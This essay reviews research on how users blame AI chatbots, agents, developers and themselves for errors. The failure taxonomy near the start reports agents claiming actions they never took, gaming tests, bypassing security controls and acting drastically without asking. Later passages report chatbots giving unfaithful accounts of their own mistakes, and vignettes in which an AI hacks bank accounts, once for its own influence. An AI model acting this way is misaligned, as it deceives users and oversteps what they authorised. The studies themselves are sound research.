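People who hand a whole task to an agent have more to check, since the agent also decides how to do it. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

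| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | It ignores an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | It reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | It takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | It states a doubtful answer with too much certainty | 6.8% |
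| Exposure of information | It reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | It passes a test without doing the job | 1.9% |

The shares show what people post about, which is not necessarily what happens most often. Coders also dominated the largest communities.

Mittal and colleagues left out outages and slow responses because they considered these infrastructure problems. Their categories therefore cover only what an agent does wrong, such as booking a hotel nobody asked for. Users can't always tell the two kinds of problem apart. In the largest category, with 15.4 per cent of failures, the agent keeps running without making progress, and a person waiting for it might well think the service was slow.

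The researchers also excluded cases where an agent wasn't capable of the task. If the agent in the train example misread the timetable, the error might not count as a failure of conduct, but if it reported checking a timetable that it never opened, that would count as misrepresentation. Either way, the traveller finds the same wrong time in the calendar and may not know which happened.

In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of agents read short scenarios based on the posts. Each participant rated five kinds of failure from 1 to 5 for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across all 23 kinds, participants tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They gave an agent that gets round a security control an average severity of 4.24 and expected this failure to be hard to notice. An agent that asks for permission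 unnecessarily got an average severity of 1.93.

These ratings are opinions about scenarios, so they don't establish that people miss serious failures more often. Participants may have rated some failures as serious because they thought they would miss them. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who only found it plausible did, but people can't report experiencing a failure they missed.

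Participants had noticed many more kinds of error than they recalled unprompted. When asked at the start for an example of their own, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of this kind, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants had read the scenarios, every category was familiar to at least some of them from experience. For example, 13 of the 16 who rated excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A study of blame that begins by asking people to recall an AI error will therefore collect an unrepresentative sample of the errors people notice.

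After a failure, people mostly try to manage the agent better. Among participants who had experienced the failure they were rating, the most common long-term remedy was changing their instructions (36 per cent of remedies). They tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand if it had misreported what it did. One participant discarded all the agent's changes and redid the fix manually, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

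Rewriting an instruction is weak evidence that a user blames the old one (an internal attribution), because users can edit their instructions but not the model, whatever they think caused the error. Rewriting also doesn't show whether they regret having delegated the task. In another study, users often did regret delegating after an agent exceeded its authority, even when the task succeeded.

### When a mistake seems normal

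People who notice an error don't always ask why it happened. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) propose that a chatbot's small mistakes seem more normal when the chatbot seems human, because people expect humans to make them. Users then try less hard to find a cause, and their satisfaction with the service falls less. This fits Weiner's account of when people look for causes, since a human manner makes the mistake less surprising but no less bad. Two experiments generally supported the theory.

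Earlier work by three of the same researchers suggests a different explanation. Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024), in *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, considered whether seeming human might help a chatbot that makes errors by changing how users explain the error or by meeting their desire for social contact. In two online experiments with 252 participants, satisfaction rose because the chatbot met that desire. So people may forgive a likeable chatbot without thinking any differently about its mistake.

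In *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021) gave a chatbot human-like typing errors in an experiment with 228 participants. The errors did not make the chatbot seem more human. Participants' comments attributed the errors to the developer, so some participants had evidently looked for a cause even for a misspelt word.

*Artificial Normality* concerns minor errors, and the effect may well not extend to serious ones. "To err is human" applies only to the sorts of errors that humans make. People might excuse a booking clerk who misheard a time, but they would question one who sold a ticket for a train that doesn't exist. Someone who has missed a job interview because of an error also has practical reasons to find the cause, such as getting a refund or preventing a repeat. If Vanneste and Puranam are right that people feel more betrayed by software that seems like an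 agent, a human manner could make a serious error harder to forgive.

Brendel and colleagues conclude that a human-like design matters most for chatbots that are prone to errors, such as those built on language models. This is reasonable advice for a company that wants satisfied customers, but it is less good for the customers, since those who never wonder why a chatbot got a time wrong are also less likely to report the fault or start checking its answers. The finding also complicates experiments on blame, because asking participants who was responsible prompts them to look for a cause, which some would not have done on their own.

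### What users say to a chatbot that is wrong

About one user in ten is aggressive towards chatbots, for example by swearing at them when they make errors, according to *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023). Other users argue with the chatbot. For a master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), Erdal searched almost a million ChatGPT conversations for users who kept pursuing an error over several messages. Erdal removed conversations that were short, not in English or largely offensive, or that contained computer code, then searched the remaining 98,000 for words such as "wrong" and for repeated apologies by the chatbot. This search found 24 exchanges. Erdal analysed six closely and identified four ways users held the chatbot to account.

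Some users contradicted the AI system. One had asked about a Canadian court case in which a patient won the right to stop her own treatment, and got an account of a girl whose parents had refused blood transfusions. The user replied that this was incorrect and that the case concerned the right to withdraw medical care. Another user corrected the system more gently, with a question: "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Erdal calls both replies "counterinformings" because the user answers one piece of information with another.

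Others tested the chatbot with a question to which they already knew the answer. Some suggested a cause for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it. The user who had gently corrected it about an asteroid's catalogue number then asked "did you hallucinate?", and another asked whether it had deceived them. The fourth practice was to complain directly. A user who had received several wrong links to a laptop support page called the chatbot both "a robot" and "mister" in the sentence that gave the thesis its title.

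Erdal concludes that users treat chatbots as something between a faulty instrument and a party that has to answer for its conduct. The evidence that users hold chatbots accountable is weaker than it looks, because a chat log shows whom people address, which may not be whom they blame. A user who was furious with OpenAI might well have typed the same complaint to the chatbot, since it is the only party in the conversation that can reply.

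The 24 exchanges also don't show how common these practices are, because Erdal looked for users who persisted and left out everyone who gave up after the first wrong answer.

### Which apology people prefer

The chatbot in these conversations nearly always apologised. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 162 participants on what kind of apology people want. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user pointed out a chatbot's error, and chose between two apologies, each followed by the same successful correction.

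The researchers compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added how the error happened, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the error could cause. Every participant compared each pair of apologies for each of three errors.

| Error | What the chatbot did | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Gave the wrong time for a booking | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
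| Bias | Suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes problem-solving | Empathic, with no clear difference between the other two |
| Fabrication | Cited an article that does not exist | No clear preference |

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, and about half of those who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. In the bias case, however, the chatbot attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought this explanation shifted the blame or made excuses for sexism.

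For the invented article, more people chose the explanation than either alternative, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no model for an apology for inventing a source, because a person who did so would be lying, and habitual liars rarely apologise when caught. One participant called it "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make." Participants were also less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article than after the wrong booking time, which is another reason to doubt that people would see every AI error as normal.

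The experiment measured which apology people preferred, not whether it restored their trust. Alice was satisfied every time, and participants could not choose no apology. A user who has missed a train may care more about the refund than the apology.

Participants rated chatbots low on control over their actions and responsibility for the consequences, with an average of 2.53 on a scale from 1 to 7. In the comments explaining these ratings, 39 per cent said that a chatbot is only programmed code, 31 per cent said that humans control it, and 30 per cent said that it is a machine without consciousness.

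The comments about code and consciousness mostly give reasons why the chatbot is not responsible, without saying who is, so they don't show how participants divided blame. Only the comments about humans hold someone else responsible, and that includes both developers and users. Ashktorab and colleagues write that participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company behind the chatbot, but they give no figures for how participants split responsibility among the three.

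About 12 per cent of participants attributed the wrong booking time to the user, for example because of unclear input. The figure was 10 per cent for the biased suggestion and 4 per cent for the invented article. For the biased suggestion, 12 per cent mentioned programming and 9 per cent training data. So a minority will attribute an error to the user even when the chatbot has admitted a mistake. But participants were judging Alice rather than themselves, and people who had lost something themselves might be slower to suspect their own wording.

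### Is a chatbot's explanation evidence of the cause?

The researchers in the apology study wrote the explanations to fit the errors, so participants could take them at face value. Users of real chatbots can't be sure that the explanations they get are accurate. The user who complained about the laptop links was told that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although the chatbot had never checked it. The user who asked about the asteroid was told that the wrong number was "not a hallucination but rather an error", and a few messages later that the chatbot had possibly confused two pieces of information.

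Erdal calls this performative accountability, because the model can process the text of its earlier answer but has no memory of why it gave that answer. Erdal cites an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly stated that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked if it was sure, it apologised for having misspoken and gave the right answer. When asked again, it apologised for the right answer and went back to the wrong one.

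Researchers distinguish between a plausible explanation, which sounds reasonable to people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether models' explanations of their own answers are faithful, partly because a model may say what seems to please the user. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the two are hard to study separately. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), researchers changed only the wording around a task, and models described their own state differently even though it had not changed in any way that affected the task.

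*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closest to showing what happens when a user complains about an error. Six leading models misjudged which text a teenager had written and had to explain the mistake once it was revealed. Only 4 of 603 explanations blamed the text or the set-up. One model opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and 68 of them mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping. The paper concludes that such explanations are plausible text, not a record of what produced the judgement.

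The models may still have been right to look for the fault in themselves, since they got their task wrong. A better test would include errors caused by badly worded questions, to see whether the models then attributed the errors to the wording. If they still accepted the fault, their admissions of fault could not help a user tell whether an error came from an unreliable chatbot or a carelessly worded request.

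*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It had some models predict how another model would respond to altered versions of a question, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. For the best models, the explanation corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so it must contain some real information about how the model decides. But explanations can also mislead badly. When asked whether a car should swerve, one model gave an explanation implying that it would make the same choice if the pedestrians' genders were swapped, but its choice changed. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

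Explanations may improve as models do. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer about it would change. Larger models succeeded much more often (the correlation with size was 0.87), which suggests that they were better at identifying what their answers depended on. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, so size may help only up to a point. Developers could also train models to give more faithful explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) found that training improved faithfulness on three classification tasks, with signs that the improvements carried over to tasks outside the training.

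These more encouraging results mostly concern what a model's answers generally depend on, but a user usually wants to know why one particular answer went wrong, which is harder to test. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they have to judge whether an explanation is faithful to that reasoning by indirect measures, which can give different results. So a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake can at best suggest where to look for the cause.

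Even so, a chatbot's explanation of its error may influence whom and what people blame. In the apology study, the chatbot attributed the wrong booking time to a failure to allow for time zones, which sounds like a passing slip. It attributed the invented article to the way it generates text from patterns without checking, which sounds permanent. According to Weiner's theory, a user who believes the first kind of explanation is more likely to use the chatbot again. A developer therefore has some incentive to make its chatbot describe errors as slips, whatever caused them.

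Users of an AI agent often have better evidence about an error than the agent's own explanation. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users screenshots or short replays of what the agent did, since its own report may be inaccurate. If the traveller's agent says it confused two time zones, a record of its actions can show whether it opened the timetable and what time was on the page. The traveller can also ask it to enter a few more journeys in the calendar. If only the ones that cross a time zone are entered an hour late, the agent's explanation is probably right.

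## Does having chosen the system change whom users blame?

Luhmann expected that when something fails, people who chose to depend on it would consider blaming their own choice, while people who saw no alternative would blame only things outside themselves. Researchers can't test this with ordinary complaints, because people who choose a chatbot differ from people who end up with one. Someone who prefers the chatbot to the telephone may be more patient with software, or better at wording questions, and either could affect whom they blame.

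A proper test would give everyone the same system and the same error, decide at random who gets a choice, and ask participants to rate separately how much they blame themselves, the system and the company that provides it. Suppose, with invented ratings, that participants without a choice give themselves 2 out of 10 for blame and the company 8, while those with a choice give themselves 4 and the company 8. Choice has doubled self-blame without changing how much they blame the company. If they had to divide 100 points between themselves and the company in those proportions, the company's share would fall from 80 to 67, and choice would seem to make them blame the company less.

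Self-blame also needs to be broken down by what users blame themselves for. A traveller whose AI agent entered the wrong departure time might think "I should not have used it", "I should have said which time zone I meant" or "I should have checked". All three are internal attributions, but only "I should not have used it" is about the decision to trust, which is the kind of self-blame Luhmann had in mind. A passenger who had no alternative to the rail company's chatbot has no reason to regret using it, but can still regret wording a question badly.

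### Customers who had to use a chatbot

Castillo, Canhoto and Said (2024), in *When AI-chatbots disappoint*, come closest to testing whether having chosen the system changes whom users blame. In 39 initial interviews, people distinguished chatbots they had used voluntarily from those they had felt forced to use. Castillo (2022), a doctoral thesis on the same research, also describes customers who felt deceived into using one. The experiments that followed dealt only with forced use.

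The two experiments had 315 and 324 participants in the United States, who talked to a working chatbot programmed to play a customer service role. Half of them had to use it, and the other half were given the illusion of choosing between the chatbot and another way of contacting the company. The plan in *When Chatbots Fail* (Castillo, Canhoto and Said, 2022) was to assign participants to these groups at random. An illusion of choice is enough because Luhmann's distinction depends on whether people perceive an alternative. It also prevents patient or skilful users from sorting themselves into one group.

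The researchers measured the three dimensions of Weiner's theory. When the service failed, participants who had been forced to use the chatbot saw the company more strongly as the cause. They were also more inclined to think that the company could have prevented the failure and that it would happen again. The same pattern appeared in both service settings. This is good evidence that taking away people's choice increases how much they blame the provider.

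The reason for the effect is less certain. Castillo and colleagues attribute it to disappointed expectations. Participants who were forced to use the chatbot found it further below what they had expected, and participants who were more disappointed held the company more responsible. Forced participants may have expected more because a company that offers only a chatbot implies that the chatbot can do the job. But the researchers could randomly assign only choice, not disappointment, and a participant who was already angry with the company might have said afterwards that they had expected better.

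Luhmann would say that people forced to use the chatbot blame the company because they have no decision of their own to regret, whatever they had expected. Annoyance at being forced would also lead them to blame the company. Comparing forced and voluntary use of a chatbot that works would show how much of the blame comes from annoyance, since annoyance should lower people's opinion of the company even when nothing goes wrong.

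Castillo and colleagues report only attributions to the company, so their findings don't test the other half of the prediction, that participants who had a choice would blame themselves more. Some interviews suggest that self-blame may be rare. *The Dark Side of AI-powered Service Interactions* drew on interviews with 27 customers about bad encounters with chatbots, and the trade publication Inside Retail Asia reported that customers blamed the company rather than themselves when communication failed. But interviews can't show whether having a choice would have made a difference.

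In *Forced chatbot interactions* (Castillo, Canhoto and Said, 2021), customers also held the company more responsible for failures of the technology than for failures in the process. This may be because a breakdown is plainly the company's problem, while a conversation that goes round in circles leaves some doubt about whether the customer explained things properly. The severity of the failure also affected how responsible customers held the company. That fits Luhmann's view that small losses give people little to regret, but it fits almost any other theory of blame equally well.

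These experiments also differ from Luhmann's essay, in which confident people don't consider an alternative. When a company refuses to let a customer deal with a human, the customer usually knows about that alternative and wants it. The experiments therefore compare choice with coercion and leave out the traveller who reads an AI summary without ever thinking about it. Nobody forced that traveller to use the AI, so there may be no resentment to add to the blame. An experiment could include such people by putting the AI inside a product participants already use and not mentioning alternatives.

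### Regret after a task that went well

AI agents raise a different problem, because people may be unhappy with an action even when the agent carried it out properly. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files and send messages. All of the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. The researchers supplied made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions and wrote down what had been most confusing or risky. The table gives the averages for three of the questions.

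| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule. The importance of the task doesn't explain this, because the researchers had designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only named a file, which the students could open and check, while the email went to someone else and couldn't be taken back.

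OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students. All 20 mentioned this in their comments, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. Eight were also surprised that the agent had saved a file to the computer when they asked for a schedule. Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, rather than that it made a mistake.

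However, they inferred regret from students' comments rather than asking about it directly. These students had rated the result as successful, then expressed regret or discomfort about what the agent had done. The evidence of a good result is also weakest for the email, since its success rating was the lowest of the five and varied the most. Some students were probably dissatisfied with the email itself.

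The students' comments express both regret at their own decisions and resentment of what the agent did. One student focused on the user's choice and thought it "might be risky to ask OpenClaw to send the email" unchecked. Another admitted telling the agent to send the email but still faulted the design, saying there should have been a guardrail so that a person would review it first. A third found it "scary" to see the agent send emails and change files "without my permission".

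Most of this is closer to resentment, or at least criticism of the product, than to regret. When the researchers asked what safeguards the students wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger prompts for confirmation, both of which are changes to the agent. None of the students refused to use it again, although nine would keep it to low-risk personal tasks. People who regretted delegating a job would presumably be keener to do the next one themselves.

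The students also had little of their own to regret, because the researchers had picked the agent and written the tasks, including one to draft and send an email. A student could regret how they had worded an instruction, but not the decision to hand the job over, which the researchers had made. To test for regret, the researchers would have to let a random half of the students decide whether to write the email themselves. They could then ask "Do you wish you had written it yourself?" separately from "Should the agent have asked you first?"

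Twenty students from one department are a small sample, but the difference in their wish for approval is too large to attribute to chance. Other weaknesses matter more. Every student did the email task second, so some of the reaction may have been surprise at seeing an agent act for the first time. The researchers measured trust with one question, so we can't tell whether students doubted the agent's writing or doubted that it would wait for their approval. They also asked what was most confusing or risky, which invited complaints, so the fact that all 20 students had the same complaint is less striking than it sounds. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly a reaction to one version of one agent, which sends emails without showing a draft. The students might have had no complaints about an agent that showed them the draft.

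The study does show that people can blame someone even when there was no error. A theory that begins with something going wrong, as Luhmann's does, can't account for a student who thinks the email was fine but objects to its being sent.

### Blaming the prompt

People are quick to find fault with other users. For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly. In one, it told a user after a rough day that they might simply be a failure. In another, it planned a trip to Hawaii with a hotel inside a volcano.

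For every conversation, some participants blamed the person using the chatbot. Many asked why the user had not closed it or switched to another. More experienced users often blamed the prompt, including one who thought the user "did not give clear parameters". Others blamed whoever had programmed the chatbot. When a chatbot revealed that it had been using years of conversations to improve itself and make money, five participants thought the user should have known.

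"You can always just walk away," said one participant in Banks's study. The participant treats having a choice as a reason to blame the user, much as Luhmann would expect, except that the blame comes from an onlooker rather than from the user. By the same reasoning, onlookers should blame a passenger less if the passenger has no alternative to the rail company's chatbot, but Banks did not vary whether the user had an alternative.

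Criticism of the prompt applies both to people who chose the system and to people who were required to use it. Those who make this criticism think better wording would have prevented the error, so in Weiner's terms they see the cause as controllable. That may be why it came from experienced users, who have often seen a reworded question get a better answer. If they apply the same standard to themselves, they should blame themselves more than beginners do. But they may apply it only to others, since people who are proud of their prompting have some reason to believe that errors happen to those who are bad at it.

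Onlookers put some blame on users even when the request was harmless. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. None of this is evidence of self-blame, because no participant in either study was judging their own failure.

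### Credit for success and blame for failure

Much of the research on how people judge their own failures is evidence against Luhmann's view. People tend to claim more responsibility than a partner for a joint success and less for a joint failure, which is called the self-serving bias. In a typical experiment, two people work on a task together and the researchers tell them they have succeeded or failed, regardless of how they actually did. Each then says privately how much they and their partner contributed.

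*Psychological Implications of Customer Participation in Co-Production* (Bendapudi and Leone, 2003) reviews experiments on the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame others for failure. The bias didn't appear in an early experiment in which pairs used a knob to hold a moving cursor steady, perhaps because the task was so unfamiliar. When pairs made decisions together, strangers showed the bias and blamed each other for failure, while friends accepted responsibility for failure as well as success. People who feel close to a chatbot may likewise be slower to blame it than people who see it as a tool, but this is a guess, because nobody in these experiments had a machine as a partner.

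Bendapudi and Leone asked whether customers show the same bias towards companies. They reasoned that a customer who does part of the work, and gets a better result than expected, will claim some of the credit and so be less satisfied with the company than a customer who did nothing. After a bad result, a fair-minded customer who had done part of the work would accept some of the blame and think better of the company, while a self-serving one would be just as dissatisfied as someone who had only watched. Their first study found that satisfaction with the same outcome depended on whether the customer had taken part, as the bias predicts.

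In their second study, which is more relevant to Luhmann, giving customers a choice about whether to take part reduced the bias when the outcome was worse than expected. Customers who had chosen to take part were more willing to accept some responsibility for a bad result, roughly as Luhmann predicted. But they were choosing whether to do some of the work, like a passenger who agrees to type in their own journey details, not which system to depend on. The study also dates from a time when the other party was a firm with human employees.

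### Taking the blame for an AI partner

People seem to accept more responsibility for a mistake when their partner is an AI than when it is a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants imagined processing loan applications at a bank with one partner, either a colleague or an AI system. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and nothing in the story indicated which of the two was at fault. Participants divided responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100.

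In the first experiment, participants gave themselves 47.8 points when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was a colleague. In the third, the figures were 58.9 and 48.5. The difference was similar for a serious offence and a filing error. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a belief that an AI is less free to act than a person.

The fourth experiment compared people's judgements of themselves with their judgements of somebody else, an employee called Jo.

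| Who was on the team | Partner was a colleague | Partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| Jo | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In Nyilasy and colleagues' study, working with an AI raised the human share of the blame for everyone, but people still favoured themselves over Jo by about as much. Participants were about 10 points easier on themselves than on Jo when the partner was a colleague, and 8.5 points easier when it was an AI. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the effect is strong enough to overcome the self-serving bias.

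These results still don't fit well with Luhmann's account of internal attribution. The bank had paired the partners, so participants had no decision to regret, yet those who worked with an AI took around half of the responsibility or more. The most likely explanation is that they thought they should have checked. An employee can feel responsible for supervising a system that somebody else chose, which Luhmann's account leaves out.

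The sliders may also have exaggerated the self-blame. Participants had to divide responsibility between themselves and the AI, and could not assign any to the bank that had bought the system or the company that had built it. Anyone who thought it absurd to hold software responsible therefore had to blame themselves. The job was also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by admitting fault. A real loan officer facing dismissal might blame the AI more.

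People who actually lose something during a task may behave differently. Parakh and Feigh (2026) give a small example in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Once a minute, players decided how to divide five aircraft between the two, and they saw their final score only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes. They earned between $15 and $25, depending on how well they did.

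Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming one of the advisers, often the wrong one. The players had made every final decision themselves, so this looks like the self-serving bias. But the evidence is indirect, because a player who defends differently in the next game may be blaming either the defence adviser or their own use of its advice.

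The confusion about causes is probably the more general finding. People find it hard to tell which decision in a chain went wrong. An AI agent that plans a journey makes many small decisions before the traveller sees the result, so a traveller who misses a connection may regret choosing the agent when the cause was an ambiguous word in the request. Parakh and Feigh also cite earlier work in which people shared the responsibility for good outcomes but blamed a single party for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this pattern, because a purely self-serving person would always blame the AI.

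### How to tell regret from self-defence

Luhmann's account and the self-serving bias differ most in what they imply about people who had a choice. Luhmann thinks having chosen gives people a reason to look at their own part in a failure. But if people mainly protect their opinion of themselves, their choice is one more thing they have to defend. A traveller who used an AI agent against a friend's advice and then missed the train may find it easier to be furious with the developer than to admit to poor judgement.

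The existing evidence slightly favours Luhmann. Castillo and colleagues found that customers who chose the system blamed the company less than those who were forced to use it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if choosers defended themselves by blaming others. Bendapudi and Leone's second study points the same way. But the forced customers may have had a grievance that outweighed any defensiveness among the choosers, and neither result shows anyone regretting a choice of software.

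Both ideas can also be true, since a traveller can blame an error entirely on the agent and still wish they had booked the ticket by hand. Researchers who asked only "how responsible are you?" would count that traveller as evidence against Luhmann.

An experiment could separate them by letting half of the participants choose between two booking agents that run the same software under different names, and assigning one to the other half. The agent would succeed or fail at random, and participants would lose part of their payment if it failed, to give them something to regret. Afterwards they would rate their regret at having used the agent, their own part in the result, and how much blame or credit the agent and the company deserved.

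If Luhmann is right, choosers will report more regret after a failure than people who had no choice, and may blame the company just as much. The self-serving bias predicts that participants will claim credit when the booking works and deny responsibility when it doesn't, and that choosers will do so more. Offering everyone a second booking with either agent would also help, because people may deny in a questionnaire that they chose badly. If choosers stay with the agent that failed more often than people who were assigned it, they are probably defending their decision.

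## Does seeing the system as an agent move blame onto it?

Besides having a choice, the traveller who hands a booking to an AI agent may see the software as having aims of its own, while the passenger stuck with a rail company's chatbot may see it as a search box that answers in sentences. People blame a careless assistant more readily than a search box, so when an error comes from software that seems more like an agent, they may blame the software more, and perhaps the company and themselves less.

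### How people arrive at blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose a path model, which describes the route to blame as a series of questions.

1. Has something happened that breaks a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, did the agent have a good reason, such as self-defence?
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have prevented it (capacity)?

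If no agent caused the event, people may be angry or sad, as they are about bad weather, but they have nobody to blame. Capacity includes being able to foresee the event as well as stop it. People don't have to work through every question each time. For example, anyone who hears that a driver has killed a pedestrian already knows that drivers must avoid this, and mostly wonders whether this driver could have.

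Something that causes harm is a candidate for blame only if it can understand norms, remember them and change its behaviour to fit them, which is why people don't blame infants. Malle and colleagues think blame exists to regulate behaviour, so it makes most sense to blame someone who could act differently next time.

If the traveller sees the AI agent that entered the wrong departure time as a tool, they will look for a person to blame, such as the staff who should have tested it or themselves for not checking the ticket. If they see it as an agent, they may also blame it, because it could and should have opened the timetable.

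Under the model, blaming the software doesn't have to reduce blame for the people who used or sold it. Parents can blame a babysitter who fell asleep and also blame the childcare agency that never checked the babysitter's references. People should be blamed less only if the software's independence made the error harder for them to foresee or prevent. Even then, they may deserve blame for using or selling something so unpredictable.

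In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) applied the path model to wrong AI decisions in high-risk situations. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought that party should and could have prevented the error. Seeing a mind in the AI was only indirectly linked to blaming it. Self-blame was linked to being able to recognise the AI's classification error, which fits the previous section's suggestion that people blame themselves for not checking. In a separate study, making the AI more transparent led people to blame it less, possibly because users who can see how a system reached its answer have a better chance of catching the mistake.

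### When the AI chooses the method

Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* most directly tests what happens when an AI seems to act for itself. It reports five experiments with British and American participants, who read about an exchange between an AI and a user called Henry Brown, after which hackers' methods cost a fictional bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings were separate, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

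In the first experiment, mentioned in the previous section, Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack accounts. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than him (78 against 45). Of their explanations for these ratings, 26 per cent referred to intent or foreseeability, 20 per cent to autonomy, 18 per cent to breaking a norm, and only 6 per cent to the AI's capabilities.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself. When Brown told it to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank, the AI's blame score was 47 and Brown's was 87. When he asked only for money, the AI scored 74 and Brown 50, much as in the first experiment. In another version, Brown asked for nothing but told the AI that he had political projects and wanted to fund a campaign, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence. Giving the AI a goal of its own made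 no significant difference, with scores of 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown.

The path model explains why the choice of method matters so much. If Brown specifies the crime, he intends it and the AI can seem to be following orders, but if he asks only for money, the AI is the one that deliberately breaks a norm. Under the same model, though, the AI that wanted influence should also get more blame, because seeking power is presumably a worse reason for stealing than trying to please a user. Perhaps participants thought that once the AI had chosen to rob a bank, its motive hardly mattered.

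Brown's score of 49 is also surprisingly high for someone who only talked about his plans. The ratings varied widely, so the average probably combines low ratings from people who thought him innocent with higher ones from people who thought he should have known better.

In the third experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares its average blame scores with those from the second experiment.

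| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Brown | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI | Brown | 57 | 87 |
| Generate money | Brown | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Generate money | AI | Brown | 26 | 94 |

Participants gave Brown the same score for ordering the crime as for carrying it out. They blamed the AI less than Brown in every role, although its blame came closer to a human level when it chose the method itself. They may have blamed it less partly because they doubted that an AI can refuse a criminal order, even though a person can. The reversed stories, in which the AI wanted the money to launch its own political campaign, were also rather implausible, and some participants may not have taken them seriously.

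### Adding a developer, or taking the AI apart

Participants in the first three experiments could not blame the company that made the AI, but in the fourth they could blame its developer. In one version, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. The developer had done too little security testing, and more might have revealed the danger. Participants gave the developer a blame score of 82, the AI 68 and Brown 36. In the other version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI to beat competitors despite finding in tests that it could suggest ways to attack banks. Brown's score was 88, the developer's 78 and the AI's 49.

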